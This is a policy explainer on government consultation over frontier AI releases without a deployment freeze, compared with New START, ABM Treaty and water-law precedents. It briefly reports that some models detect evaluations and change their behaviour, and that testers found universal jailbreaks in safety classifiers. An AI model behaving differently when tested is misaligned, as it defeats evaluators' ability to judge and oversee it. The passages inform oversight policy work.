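# Consulting on new frontier AI capabilities before release, without a deployment freeze

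## What is consultation without a deployment freeze?

Consultation without a deployment freeze is an arrangement in which a government gets warning of a new AI capability and can raise concerns before the model that has it is released. Those responsible for the model must discuss the concerns, or have agreed to, but the developer can release the model in the meantime. The closest precedent is a clause of New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until February 2026. Either country could bring an emerging "new kind" of weapon before a joint commission, and under the American interpretation, the country that built the weapon could deploy it while the two sides talked.

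### Frontier models and how developers test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, so a model may stop counting as frontier within months. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. It lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the others developing such models. A government learns what these companies have built only if they disclose it or if someone has arranged for officials to examine it.

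Developers cannot determine a model's abilities from its training run, so they use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting that bear on biological risk. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

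Consultation depends on results like that one, because a capability has to be noticed before anyone can raise it. But the results are fallible. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the report's press release, carried by AAP. A reassuring evaluation before release may therefore be a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

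### The stages of a release

A model usually goes to work before anyone outside the company can touch it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The internal version is often the less restrained one. Companies run "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and may give them write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs. Anthropic used its Mythos model widely in-house during the later stages of its development, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

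Release begins when the developer makes the model available to outsiders, often only a selected few at first. Anthropic gave Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a handful of partners through its Project Glasswing programme. OpenAI has a similar consortium called Daybreak, according to a CNBC report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

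The next stage is public access, in which customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. The model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer keeps a good deal of control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the developer's options as monitoring use, throttling it, revoking access, and patching or retiring the model.

Some developers go further and publish the weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone can then download the model, run it locally, remove its safeguards and post the altered copy. The developer cannot withdraw the model once it is out, which is why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises choosing the release channel with particular care. The evaluation of the original model also does not carry over to altered copies. *Open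 Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends widening access in stages and adjusting safeguards before publishing the weights, but publishing them is still irreversible.

When consultation is useful depends on which of these stages is coming. A developer can still act on a concern officials raise a week after a hosted model goes public, but can do very little about one raised a week after the weights are released.

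The word "deployment" is ambiguous. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal use, reports that most definitions of "deploy" can extend beyond public or commercial release, and that some explicitly include internal use. A deployment freeze in the usual sense stops only release to outsiders, so the company's staff and automated research systems can keep using the model during the freeze.

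### Five arrangements that people confuse

Public argument about AI oversight tends to run together five arrangements that ask quite different things of a developer.

| Arrangement | What it asks of the developer | What it lets the government do |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Report a model, a risk assessment or an incident | Know about it |
| Consultation | Discuss a concern and try to resolve it | Raise the concern, ask questions, press for changes |
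| Pre-release access | Supply a working model before release | Run its own evaluations |
| Deployment freeze | Hold back release until talks or a set period end | Gain time, without a power to refuse |
| Veto | Obtain permission, or accept a refusal | Forbid the release |

Notification is one-way communication from the developer to the government. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires frontier developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that the state doesn't receive the underlying evaluation data and can't independently verify the summaries. A developer meets the requirement by filing on time, even if the summary alarms an official.

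Consultation adds a duty to respond to the duty to notify. New START dealt with notification and consultation in separate articles. One required each country to notify the other of changes in its forces, and another gave each the right to raise a new kind of weapon for discussion. If the other side disputed whether the treaty covered such a weapon, the deploying country had "to attempt to resolve the issue", according to *New START ABA*, the American government's article-by-article analysis. The deploying country could meet its duty to consult even if that attempt failed.

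Pre-release access lets officials test the model itself. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that by May 2026 five American developers had voluntarily agreed to give such access to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, and that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Developers also hand over versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can examine the models' underlying capabilities, as The Decoder reported in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Access and consultation work best together, but either can exist alone. A government may test a model without having a right to a reply about its findings, or it may have that right but only the developer's own account to rely on.

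A deployment freeze, which lawyers call a standstill, temporarily blocks release. A freeze with a fixed end date differs from a veto because it ends without anyone's approval. A freeze that lasts until the government is satisfied is effectively a veto.

Proposals for a "release gate" include an actual veto. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators eventually decide whether to authorise a high-risk model based on independent tests. If the results were inadequate, regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

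### How a release slips when nobody may forbid it

A government can delay a release even if it has no power to prohibit it. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Suppose a company wants its partners to have a model on 1 July. To offer the full window, it must have a version ready for government testers by 1 June. Offering the window delays the model by a month if it was ready to ship on 1 June, but causes no delay if the company needed June for its own safety work anyway.

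The public may wait even longer. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) that general release typically follows the partner phase, so the two delays add up. Although the scheme is voluntary, the law firm Skadden advises developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days.

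Consultation need not freeze deployment, because the talks do not have to finish before a launch. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launching it on 26 June 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios's *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman was still discussing the model with the Commerce Secretary two days before the launch, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). So far, the talks had run alongside launch preparations.

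According to OpenAI, the government then asked it to start with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, and it did. Altman said publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch. By 8 July the administration had given what press reports called a "green light" for broad release. Nobody had ordered a freeze, but general access was delayed for at least twelve days, and the delay began with a request that came out of the talks.

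### Who consults whom

The simplest relationship is between a regulator and a company in its own country. They share a legal system, and the government usually has powers over the company beyond consultation, which influence their discussions even if no official mentions them. In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which removed them from public access, two weeks before OpenAI agreed to its limited preview.

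When two states consult each other, neither can give the other orders, which is why New START relied on a joint commission. Each government owned the nuclear weapons it answered for, but a government asked about an AI model will often be answering for a private company, and may know little more about the model than the state that asked.

A state can also deal directly with a company based abroad, without a treaty authorizing it to. Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave non-public versions of their safety classifiers to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as well as to CAISI. Charnock and colleagues report that government testers found ways round the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks, and that the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

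Such arrangements depend on the company's goodwill and its home government's tolerance. The American framework under the June order was still unpublished in October 2026, and in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) listed whether it precludes sharing models with foreign governments as one of the unknowns. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, written for an Indian policy newsletter, Reddy discusses the American system in terms of AI sovereignty and who else gets access to frontier models.

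### Why the question matters now

Governments want earlier warning of new AI capabilities than they get. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risks from nuclear and biological weapons, and that frontier developers move faster than states can write rules. They say that developers, governments and security experts each have only part of the relevant information, and that no standing forum brings them together early enough. They wrote this five months after New START expired without a replacement.

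The US government does not favour the stronger remedies. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (*US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). China, by contrast, does not object to international oversight within a United Nations framework, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026).

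The White House has preferred to ask companies to police themselves. On 3 December it announced that the signatories of a voluntary accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would each form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Hiring an auditor does not give any government a right to raise a concern and get an answer, though it may well improve a company's safety work.

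### The main dispute

Critics object to consultation for opposite reasons. Some think it is too weak, because a company with close rivals can listen politely and still ship on schedule. If the company publishes the model's weights, no later agreement can bring them back. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, official bodies in Britain and the United States have acknowledged that restricting open-weight releases is among the strongest safeguards available, yet there is no clear procedure for escalating a concern to the point of restricting a release. These critics think consultation needs to be backed by a freeze or a veto.

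Others think consultation with a powerful government soon stops being consultation. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary published by the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the June order as a de facto preapproval regime whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, largely agrees. It wants Congress to create a temporary legal power to restrict models, subject to judicial review, instead of leaving restrictions to informal pressure. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, from the Atlantic Council, concludes that a developer can lose its flagship product with little warning and under criteria the public has never seen.

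The administration rejects this description, and a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. According to the legal publication Just Security, a president could not lawfully create a permit system without authority from Congress, and the courts would quickly block any attempt. These points answer the charge of formal licensing, but they apply less to a company that agrees to a request because it has just seen a competitor's model go offline.

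Shaw and his co-authors are more hopeful. They think early engagement between industry and government is the most likely way to produce rules that are technically sound and serve both commercial and security interests. Whether they are right depends on how developers behave when they are free to ignore what they are told, and on whether a government with other powers over a company can refrain from using those powers during the consultation.

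## Does a duty to consult mean a duty to wait?

A duty to consult does not by itself oblige anyone to wait. The United States read New START as setting no waiting period, but under the United Nations' 1997 convention on shared rivers, a country that plans a dam may have to hold off for six months or more while its neighbour objects. Other texts are less clear, and governments have argued for years over whether agreeing to discuss an action also obliged them to delay it.

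### New types and new kinds

New START limited intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and heavy bombers equipped for nuclear weapons. A newly designed missile that met the treaty's definition of an ICBM was a "new type". The limits applied to it automatically, and its owner could deploy it as long as the totals stayed under the caps. The owner had to exhibit the new type to the other side and give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, but it did not have to discuss whether to build the missile.

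The U.S. Department of State's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes a "new kind" as an offensive weapon of strategic range that fitted none of the treaty's definitions. The treaty's caps did not obviously apply to such a weapon, so the parties could disagree about whether it counted.

Two examples show where the border ran. When the US Senate consented to ratification in December 2010, it recorded its understanding that a ballistic missile launched from a railcar, with a range above 5,500 kilometres, would be an ICBM. A missile train would therefore have counted under the caps from the start, and the two sides would only have had to work out how the detailed rules applied to it. A boost-glide weapon is harder to classify. A rocket launches it, but it then glides through the atmosphere for much of its flight, so it may not be a ballistic missile.

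Article V(2) of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, as reproduced by NTI, gave a party that "believes that a new kind of strategic offensive arm is emerging" the right to raise the question in the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), the treaty's joint body. A government needed only a belief, and it could raise the question before the other side had deployed anything. But the wording set no deadline and placed no duty on the country building the weapon.

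The rules of the BCC filled some of the gap. The commission had to meet if either side asked, and either side could put any question within the commission's remit on the agenda. That remit included resolving whether the treaty applied to a new kind of weapon. The talks were confidential. Because these rules already let a worried government raise a new weapon, the State Department's analysis describes Article V(2) as included "only for emphasis".

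The BCC also had limited power to act on what it heard. Under Article XV, it could agree to changes to the treaty's protocol only if they did not affect substantive rights or obligations (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Substantive changes required an amendment. A government that wanted the caps to cover a new kind of weapon might therefore have needed the builder's consent twice, in the commission and again at ratification.

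### The American reading

The American position rests on a short passage in the State Department's analysis, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Treaty text* (2010) dates to 5 May 2010. The passage describes a case in which one country deploys a new long-range weapon for non-nuclear payloads and says the treaty does not cover it, but the other country disagrees. The duty to try to resolve the dispute in the BCC, with no duty to delay deployment, applies to this case.

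The no-delay sentence comes from a passage about non-nuclear weapons, so it is narrower than it sounds when people cite it as a general rule. The United States had a particular interest in protecting these weapons, and its negotiators had told the Russians that future non-nuclear systems outside the treaty's definitions would not count as "new kinds of strategic offensive arms". Under the no-delay sentence, if Russia rejected that exclusion, the United States would have to discuss the weapon but could still deploy it.

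The analysis doesn't directly address whether the same freedom extends to a new kind of nuclear weapon. The treaty's text suggests that it does, because Article V begins by permitting modernisation and replacement, subject to the treaty's other provisions, and its second paragraph doesn't require a pause for either kind of weapon.

Article VII further strengthens the American reading. It required the two governments to consult in the BCC before publicly releasing data they had obtained under the treaty, and they could release the data only "following agreement thereon". So the negotiators knew how to make an act depend on the outcome of talks in the same commission, but they did not do so for new weapons.

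The Senate then went further than the State Department in a resolution that passed by 71 votes to 26, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). The resolution required the American instrument of ratification to include the exclusion for non-nuclear systems, and stated that nothing in the treaty restricted the development and testing of those systems or prohibited their deployment. Any such limits the BCC agreed to would need a treaty amendment and the Senate's consent.

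The exclusion covered only non-nuclear weapons outside the treaty's existing definitions. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) notes that ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles counted towards the caps even with conventional warheads.

The Senate's resolution set one waiting period concerning new kinds of weapon, which could delay talks about a weapon but not the weapon itself. The president had to consult the leaders of the Foreign Relations Committee at least 15 days before any BCC meeting to resolve whether the treaty applied to a new kind.

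### The Russian reading

Russia's parliament took nearly the opposite view. The State Duma's *New START Russian Ratification Law* (2011), passed on 25 January, lists conditions for carrying out the treaty. One is that the question of extending the treaty to any new kind of strategic-range offensive weapon "must" (*dolzhen*) be resolved in the BCC before anyone deploys that weapon. This condition freezes deployment until the question is resolved, with no end date.

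English readers may have seen softer wording. The State Department's translation of an earlier draft, posted as Arms Control Wonk's *Russian New START Resolution* (2011), says that the question "should be resolved" first. *Russia ratified New START* (2011) reports that most of the changes between that draft and the final law were editorial, so the difference between "should" and "must" probably comes from the translation.

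American critics saw the danger at once. Spring, Groves and Cohen (2011) wrote in *New START*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the draft law would require the BCC to approve new weapons before deployment. This overstates the wording, because the two sides could "resolve" the question by agreeing that the treaty did not cover the weapon, and the owner could then deploy as many as it liked. But the critics had a point in practice, because either government could block a weapon by keeping the question open.

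The condition's legal weight was unclear. A domestic law instructs a country's own officials, whereas a state gives its instrument of ratification to its treaty partner. Spring and colleagues complained that the draft did not specify whether its interpretations would go into the Russian instrument, and the final law does not specify this either. They worried that if the two governments exchanged contradictory understandings, Russia could later accuse the United States of a material breach for deploying a disputed weapon.

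Others took the clash less seriously. Chernenko (2011), in *Strategic Arms Reduction Was Approved*, reported in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that neither country considered the resolutions accompanying the treaty legally binding, although experts warned that lawmakers on both sides had endangered it. The Polish research institute OSW, in *Rosja ratyfikuje i interpretuje traktat START* (2011), described the Russian law as partly an answer to the Senate's interpretations. On that view, the Duma's condition is weak evidence of what the negotiators had agreed.

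The Duma did not consistently favour restraint either. Another condition in the same law calls for Russia to develop, test and deploy new types and new kinds of weapon that can better overcome missile defences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), by 2018 Washington, in turn, was worried about Russian weapons, and Russian officials were saying that some of them fell outside the treaty's definitions.

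The American reading fits the text better, because the treaty had no standstill clause and a nearby article shows what one would have looked like. But the two countries brought the treaty into force on 5 February 2011 without resolving the disagreement.

### Older wording, and a duty to volunteer information

The direct predecessor of Article V(2) was the Second Agreed Statement to START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces the text. If a new weapon emerged that one party "considers could be a new kind of strategic offensive arm", that party had the right to raise the question in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the model for the BCC. "Could be" is a lower threshold than New START's "believes". The statement did not mention holding back deployment.

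According to the American commentary on START I, also hosted by FAS, a party could raise a weapon for discussion whether or not the other side had given a notification provided for elsewhere in the treaty, so the builder could not avoid questions by keeping quiet. A consultation right that begins only when an AI developer files a notice would lack this protection.

New START's Article VIII instead required a party to act if it determined that its own actions might "lead to ambiguous situations". The party had to take measures to preserve the treaty's viability and increase openness, which could include giving advance information about deployments or about raising the readiness of its forces. For example, a country planning to move an unusual number of missiles for maintenance could explain this beforehand, so that the other side didn't mistake the move for preparation for an attack.

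The duty was real but easy to avoid. According to the State Department's analysis, it arose only when the acting party itself decided that its actions might be ambiguous. Informing the other party in advance was one option among others, and the acting party did not have to wait for a reply. A government that disagreed could still raise the matter in the BCC. Under a similar clause, an AI developer would decide for itself whether a new capability was worth mentioning, and officials who suspected that it had decided wrongly would need a separate right to ask.

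### A treaty that required agreement

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty handled future technology differently. In Article III, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to deploy defences against strategic missiles except at a few permitted sites. At the time, such defences consisted of interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. The negotiators also foresaw systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, and wrote Agreed Statement D to deal with them.

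If either country created such a system, specific limitations on it "would be subject to discussion" in the Standing Consultative Commission and to agreement under the treaty's amendment article. Deployment was forbidden in the meantime, although the quoted words alone could suggest that no limits applied until the two sides agreed on some. The statement's opening words give its purpose, which was to secure the existing obligation not to deploy missile defences outside Article III. The talks were the only way to get permission, so the other side could block the new system by declining to agree.

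Whether a treaty permits or prohibits something by default matters more than whether it calls the talks "discussion" or "consultation". New START allowed modernisation by default, so a party could still build a new system if discussion failed, whereas the ABM Treaty's default prohibition meant it could not.

Even so, the wording of Agreed Statement D led to a bitter argument. In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included weapons in space. Article V of the ABM Treaty banned the parties from developing, testing or deploying space-based systems. On the traditional reading, the ban covered lasers as well as interceptors. A country could develop and test a laser at a fixed site on land, but not in orbit.

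In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broader reading developed by Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. It relied on the definition of a missile defence system as one "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. If the word "currently" confined the definition to the technology of 1972, the ban on testing in space covered only that technology. Agreed Statement D would be the only rule for new technology, and since it restricted only deployment, the United States could develop and test lasers in space.

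Critics replied that the treaty defined these systems by their function, countering strategic missiles, and that the list after "currently" only described what such systems then contained. They also said that Agreed Statement D was meant to reinforce the treaty's bans, so reading it as an exception to them made little sense. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiating team, rejected the new reading, as did Senator Sam Nunn after studying the negotiating record. Within days of the announcement, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the broad reading was justified but that the programme would keep to the traditional, narrow one. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

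Throughout this dispute, both camps accepted that deployment needed Soviet agreement, but they disagreed about the stages before it. Freezing one step gives the builder a reason to go as far as it can in the steps still allowed, and to argue about where each step begins. For an AI model, the equivalent gap is between internal use and release.

### What general international law requires

Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty contains one of the best-known duties to consult outside arms control. If a state has "reason to believe" that an activity planned by it or its nationals would cause potentially harmful interference with other states' peaceful activities in space, it must undertake "appropriate international consultations before proceeding".

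"Before proceeding" obliges the state to wait until it has consulted, which may not take long. The article doesn't require the state to obtain consent, and it sets no minimum period. A state that listened to objections for a month and then launched would probably have consulted in good faith, but sending a note an hour before launch would hardly count.

Article IX gives weaker protection to a state that expects interference from someone else's activity. That state "may request consultation", but this provision omits the words "before proceeding". The strongest duty therefore depends on what the acting state believes about its own plans, much as in New START's Article VIII. Article IX also covers private activity, because it refers to a state's nationals, and Article VI of the same treaty deals with the state's responsibility for that activity.

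The classic ruling on consultation and consent is the Lake Lanoux award of 1957. France wanted to divert water from a lake in the Pyrenees to generate electricity, then return an equal volume to the river upstream of Spanish users. Spain argued that the two countries' treaties required France to get Spanish agreement first. The arbitral tribunal rejected this argument because requiring prior agreement would give one state a "right of veto" that could paralyse another's authority over its own territory, and it would not presume that states had accepted such a burden.

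The tribunal held that France had to examine Spain's counterproposals and give reasonable weight to Spanish interests, although it could still prefer its own scheme. It also listed conduct that would breach good faith, including unjustified refusal to continue talks, abnormal delays and systematic refusal to consider the other side's proposals. Under this standard, a developer consulting a government would have to seriously consider the government's proposals and interests, but would not have to satisfy the government.

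*Lake Lanoux* settles what happens when talks fail, but gives less guidance on what a state may do while they continue. That was an issue in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 2010. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina. A 1975 agreement between them required notice of such projects, gave the notified country 180 days to respond, and allowed another 180 days for negotiation if it objected. After that, either country could take the dispute to the Court.

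The Court held that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties by authorising construction before the negotiating period ended. While the cooperation procedure was running, the state planning the project was "obliged not to authorize such work" and certainly not to carry it out. The Court reasoned that the negotiations would otherwise have no purpose.

But Uruguay's duty to wait ended with the negotiating period. Argentina claimed that Uruguay also had to hold off until the Court gave judgment, but the Court rejected this "no construction obligation". It also found that Uruguay had not breached its substantive environmental duties. One mill was already operating by the time of the judgment, and the Court declined to order it dismantled. It treated its finding of a procedural breach as sufficient satisfaction for Argentina.

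*Pulp Mills* does not seem to turn New START's duty to consult into a temporary freeze. The Court was interpreting an agreement with defined steps and deadlines, and New START's Article V(2) had neither. Talks about a weapon can also serve a purpose after deployment, for example by settling how to count it. The case for treating every duty to consult as a freeze is that the Court's reasoning about purpose sounds general, because consulting has little point if one side can act first. That case would be stronger for a consultation clause on open-weight AI models, which a developer cannot recall.

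The UN Watercourses Convention is much more explicit. A state planning a project that may have significant adverse effects on its neighbours must notify them, and they have six months to reply. They can get another six months if they have special difficulty assessing the plan. During this time the planning state may not go ahead without their consent. If a neighbour objects, the parties must consult and, if necessary, negotiate, and the neighbour can ask for a further six-month pause.

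These periods can add up to 18 months, so the convention does impose a freeze, but it does not give neighbours a veto. Planners can schedule around the periods, and a neighbour cannot extend them indefinitely on its own. If nobody replies in time, the planning state may proceed, subject to its general duties to use the river fairly and avoid significant harm. It can also proceed at once when public health, public safety or an equally important interest makes the project extremely urgent.

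### How a freeze gets into a consultation clause

The texts give quite different answers to a state that wants to act while talks are still running.

| Text | What the acting state may do during talks | When any wait ends |
|---|---|---|
| New START Article V(2), American reading | Deploy | There is no wait |
| New START Article V(2), Duma's condition | Develop and test, but not deploy | When the BCC resolves the question |
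| ABM Treaty, Agreed Statement D | Not deploy; the parties disputed some testing | When both sides agree |
| Outer Space Treaty Article IX | Not proceed before consulting | After appropriate consultation |
| 1975 river agreement in *Pulp Mills* | Neither authorise nor build | When the negotiating period expires |
| UN Watercourses Convention | Not go ahead during the reply period, or during talks if the neighbour asks for a pause | At a deadline, or earlier by consent |

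A hypothetical AI clause might read, "The developer shall consult the government before release and resolve any concerns." This clause imposes a freeze as well as a duty to talk, because "before release" requires the consultation to come first and "resolve" makes the developer wait until the government is satisfied. Changing "resolve" to "attempt to resolve" removes the government's veto, but the developer must still wait until someone decides that the attempt has gone on long enough.

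A fixed period solves that problem, provided the clause also covers cases where officials don't reply or the developer's information is incomplete. If the period starts only when officials declare the developer's file complete, they can lengthen the freeze by asking for more documents. But a developer can submit an inadequate file and wait for the period to run out if it starts on the day of submission. The drafter has to choose which side bears the risk of an incomplete file. The river convention addresses this by allowing one extension of known length.

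The clause must also specify which act it governs, since the ABM dispute shows how much can depend on which stages a rule covers. For hosted models, the clause could allow release during the talks and require the developer to keep discussing any concern afterwards. For open weights, a clause without a freeze needs to require consultation to start much earlier.

A drafter who wants no freeze should say so in the text that both sides accept. With New START, the sentence saying that consultation would cause no delay appeared only in the American commentary, and within nine months the Duma had written the opposite rule into Russian law. An AI agreement could settle the point in one sentence: "The developer may release the model while consultation continues." A separate sentence could require the developer to answer the government's concern by a stated date, whether or not the model has been released.

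## What happened when states used arms control channels to raise new weapons?

Arms control channels worked well for settling how to count or describe a new weapon. Countries sometimes used them to persuade another country to change how it tested or concealed something, but in the best-documented cases no country gave up a new weapon that its treaty clearly allowed. The channels failed when one side no longer cared enough about the agreement behind them.

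### How the commissions worked

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in December 1972. It handled questions about the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, a companion deal that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, and brought whatever advisers it wanted. The commissioners took turns in the chair, and no neutral body could settle a disagreement between them.

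The SCC met at least twice a year, normally in Geneva, and either commissioner could call an extra session. Its rules appear in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the transcript of a closed hearing. The commissioners tried to tell each other in advance what they wanted to discuss, but either could raise any matter within the SCC's remit without notice. They could also exchange messages between sessions. Neither could compel an answer, because under the ABM Treaty each side supplied information "on a voluntary basis".

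Governments still took the questions seriously. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, told the senators that a Soviet question reached the top of the American government the same day. American questions took longer to send because the president decided which ones to raise, after intelligence and policy officials had checked the evidence and considered whether asking would reveal how they had got it.

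The rules required the commissioners to keep the proceedings private unless both agreed to publish. Robert Buchheim, who held Graybeal's old job in 1979, thought this made the talks franker. He said Soviet officials would put up with the word "cheating" in a closed room, but not in public. Privacy also means outsiders may wait decades for the evidence. The CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), the minutes of a meeting in June of that year, did not become public until December 2003.

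New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) worked in much the same way. It also had to meet at least twice a year, and held its sixteenth session in October 2018, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. When the two sides settled an issue, their commissioners signed a numbered agreement in English and Russian. The first, the BCC's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), covers how to demonstrate equipment for playing back data from missile tests. They had signed six more by 2017. One of those six gives inspectors a way to check the cover on an American submarine missile, with a tolerance of three centimetres.

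None of the seven agreements deals with a new kind of weapon. Either government could still have raised one in the discussions, which are not public.

### The questions of the 1970s

The SCC took up its first compliance questions in early 1975, at an extra session the United States had requested. By mid-1979 the United States had raised eight questions and the Soviet Union six, according to a State Department account that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published with its hearing.

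In 1973 American intelligence noticed that the Soviet Union was building unfamiliar silos at its missile sites. The United States asked about them because, if they were for missiles, they broke the Interim Agreement's ban on new launchers. Soviet officials replied that the silos were hardened control posts for launching missiles. Later intelligence supported this explanation, and the United States closed the question in early 1977. It could keep watching the silos throughout, so it did not have to take the Soviet answer on trust.

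The dispute over the SS-19 missile was harder because the two sides had never agreed on the boundary between "light" and "heavy" intercontinental missiles. The Interim Agreement barred them from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. On the last day of the negotiations, in May 1972, the American delegation announced that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one as heavy. The Soviet delegation did not accept this.

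In April 1973, the Soviet Union began flight-testing the SS-19, a missile larger than the American statement allowed. The United States did not raise the issue in the SCC until early 1975, by which time the Soviet Union was starting to deploy it. Analysts had needed time to estimate the missile's volume, and officials had argued about how to approach the issue.

The commissioners soon handed the question to the negotiators of a new treaty, SALT II, who used the SS-19 to mark the upper limit for light missiles, although the Americans had hoped to exclude it. The treaty never came into force. Graybeal told the senators that the Soviets disregarded unilateral statements and held themselves only to the agreed text.

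Another question looks more like a success. In 1973 and 1974, the Soviet Union seemed to be using the radar of its SA-5 anti-aircraft system to track ballistic missiles. The ABM Treaty banned such tests if their purpose was to turn an anti-aircraft system into a missile defence. When the Americans asked about the activity, Soviet officials denied testing any air defence radar for that purpose and pointed out that the treaty allowed radars to take measurements at test ranges. The activity stopped soon afterwards, either because of the question or because the Soviet Union had finished its tests.

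The Soviet Union used the SCC too, asking in 1975 about a large radar that the United States was building on Shemya Island in Alaska and suggesting that it was part of a missile defence. The Americans answered that the radar was for early warning, tracking objects in space and checking Soviet compliance. Construction continued, and the radar went into operation in early 1977. This is about as close as the SCC came to pure consultation without a freeze. The State Department believed that its answer had removed the concern, but its account does not include the Soviet view.

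A second Soviet complaint did change American behaviour, though slowly. From 1973 the United States put shelters of about 2,700 square feet over missile silos while it worked on them. It said the shelters were there to keep out the weather, but they also blocked the view from Soviet satellites. In early 1977 the Americans cut the size of the shelters by almost half. The Soviet Union was still not satisfied, and the United States stopped using them in May 1979, as the two countries were finishing SALT II.

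How much credit the SCC deserves is debatable. The State Department published its account while the administration was asking the Senate to approve SALT II, so it had an incentive to present the earlier agreements as a success. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that the Soviet Union had deliberately left terms undefined to protect weapons it was developing or about to test. Graybeal similarly said that the Soviets knew how big the SS-19 would be and weren't going to agree to a limit that excluded it.

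Secrecy makes some of these arguments impossible to settle. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted, before the Americans could raise the matter, that it was late in dismantling 41 old launchers. It promised to finish by 1 June and to send no more submarines with replacement launchers on sea trials until it had. The State Department reported that the Soviet Union kept both promises. The columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that the work continued until October. Senators asked about his article at the hearing, but censors removed parts of the officials' answers from the published transcript.

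### A radar that came down and a missile with a red box

The SCC's most famous case began in the early 1980s, when the United States detected a large radar under construction deep inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence.

The United States raised the Krasnoyarsk radar in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in 1983. Soviet officials replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which the ABM Treaty permitted. Podvig and Woolf (2019) report in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that three members of Congress visited the site in 1987 and doubted that the radar would be much use for watching space. Soviet representatives eventually conceded the point in the SCC. The Soviet Union suggested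 stopping construction or changing the radar's purpose, but the United States insisted that it come down. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it.

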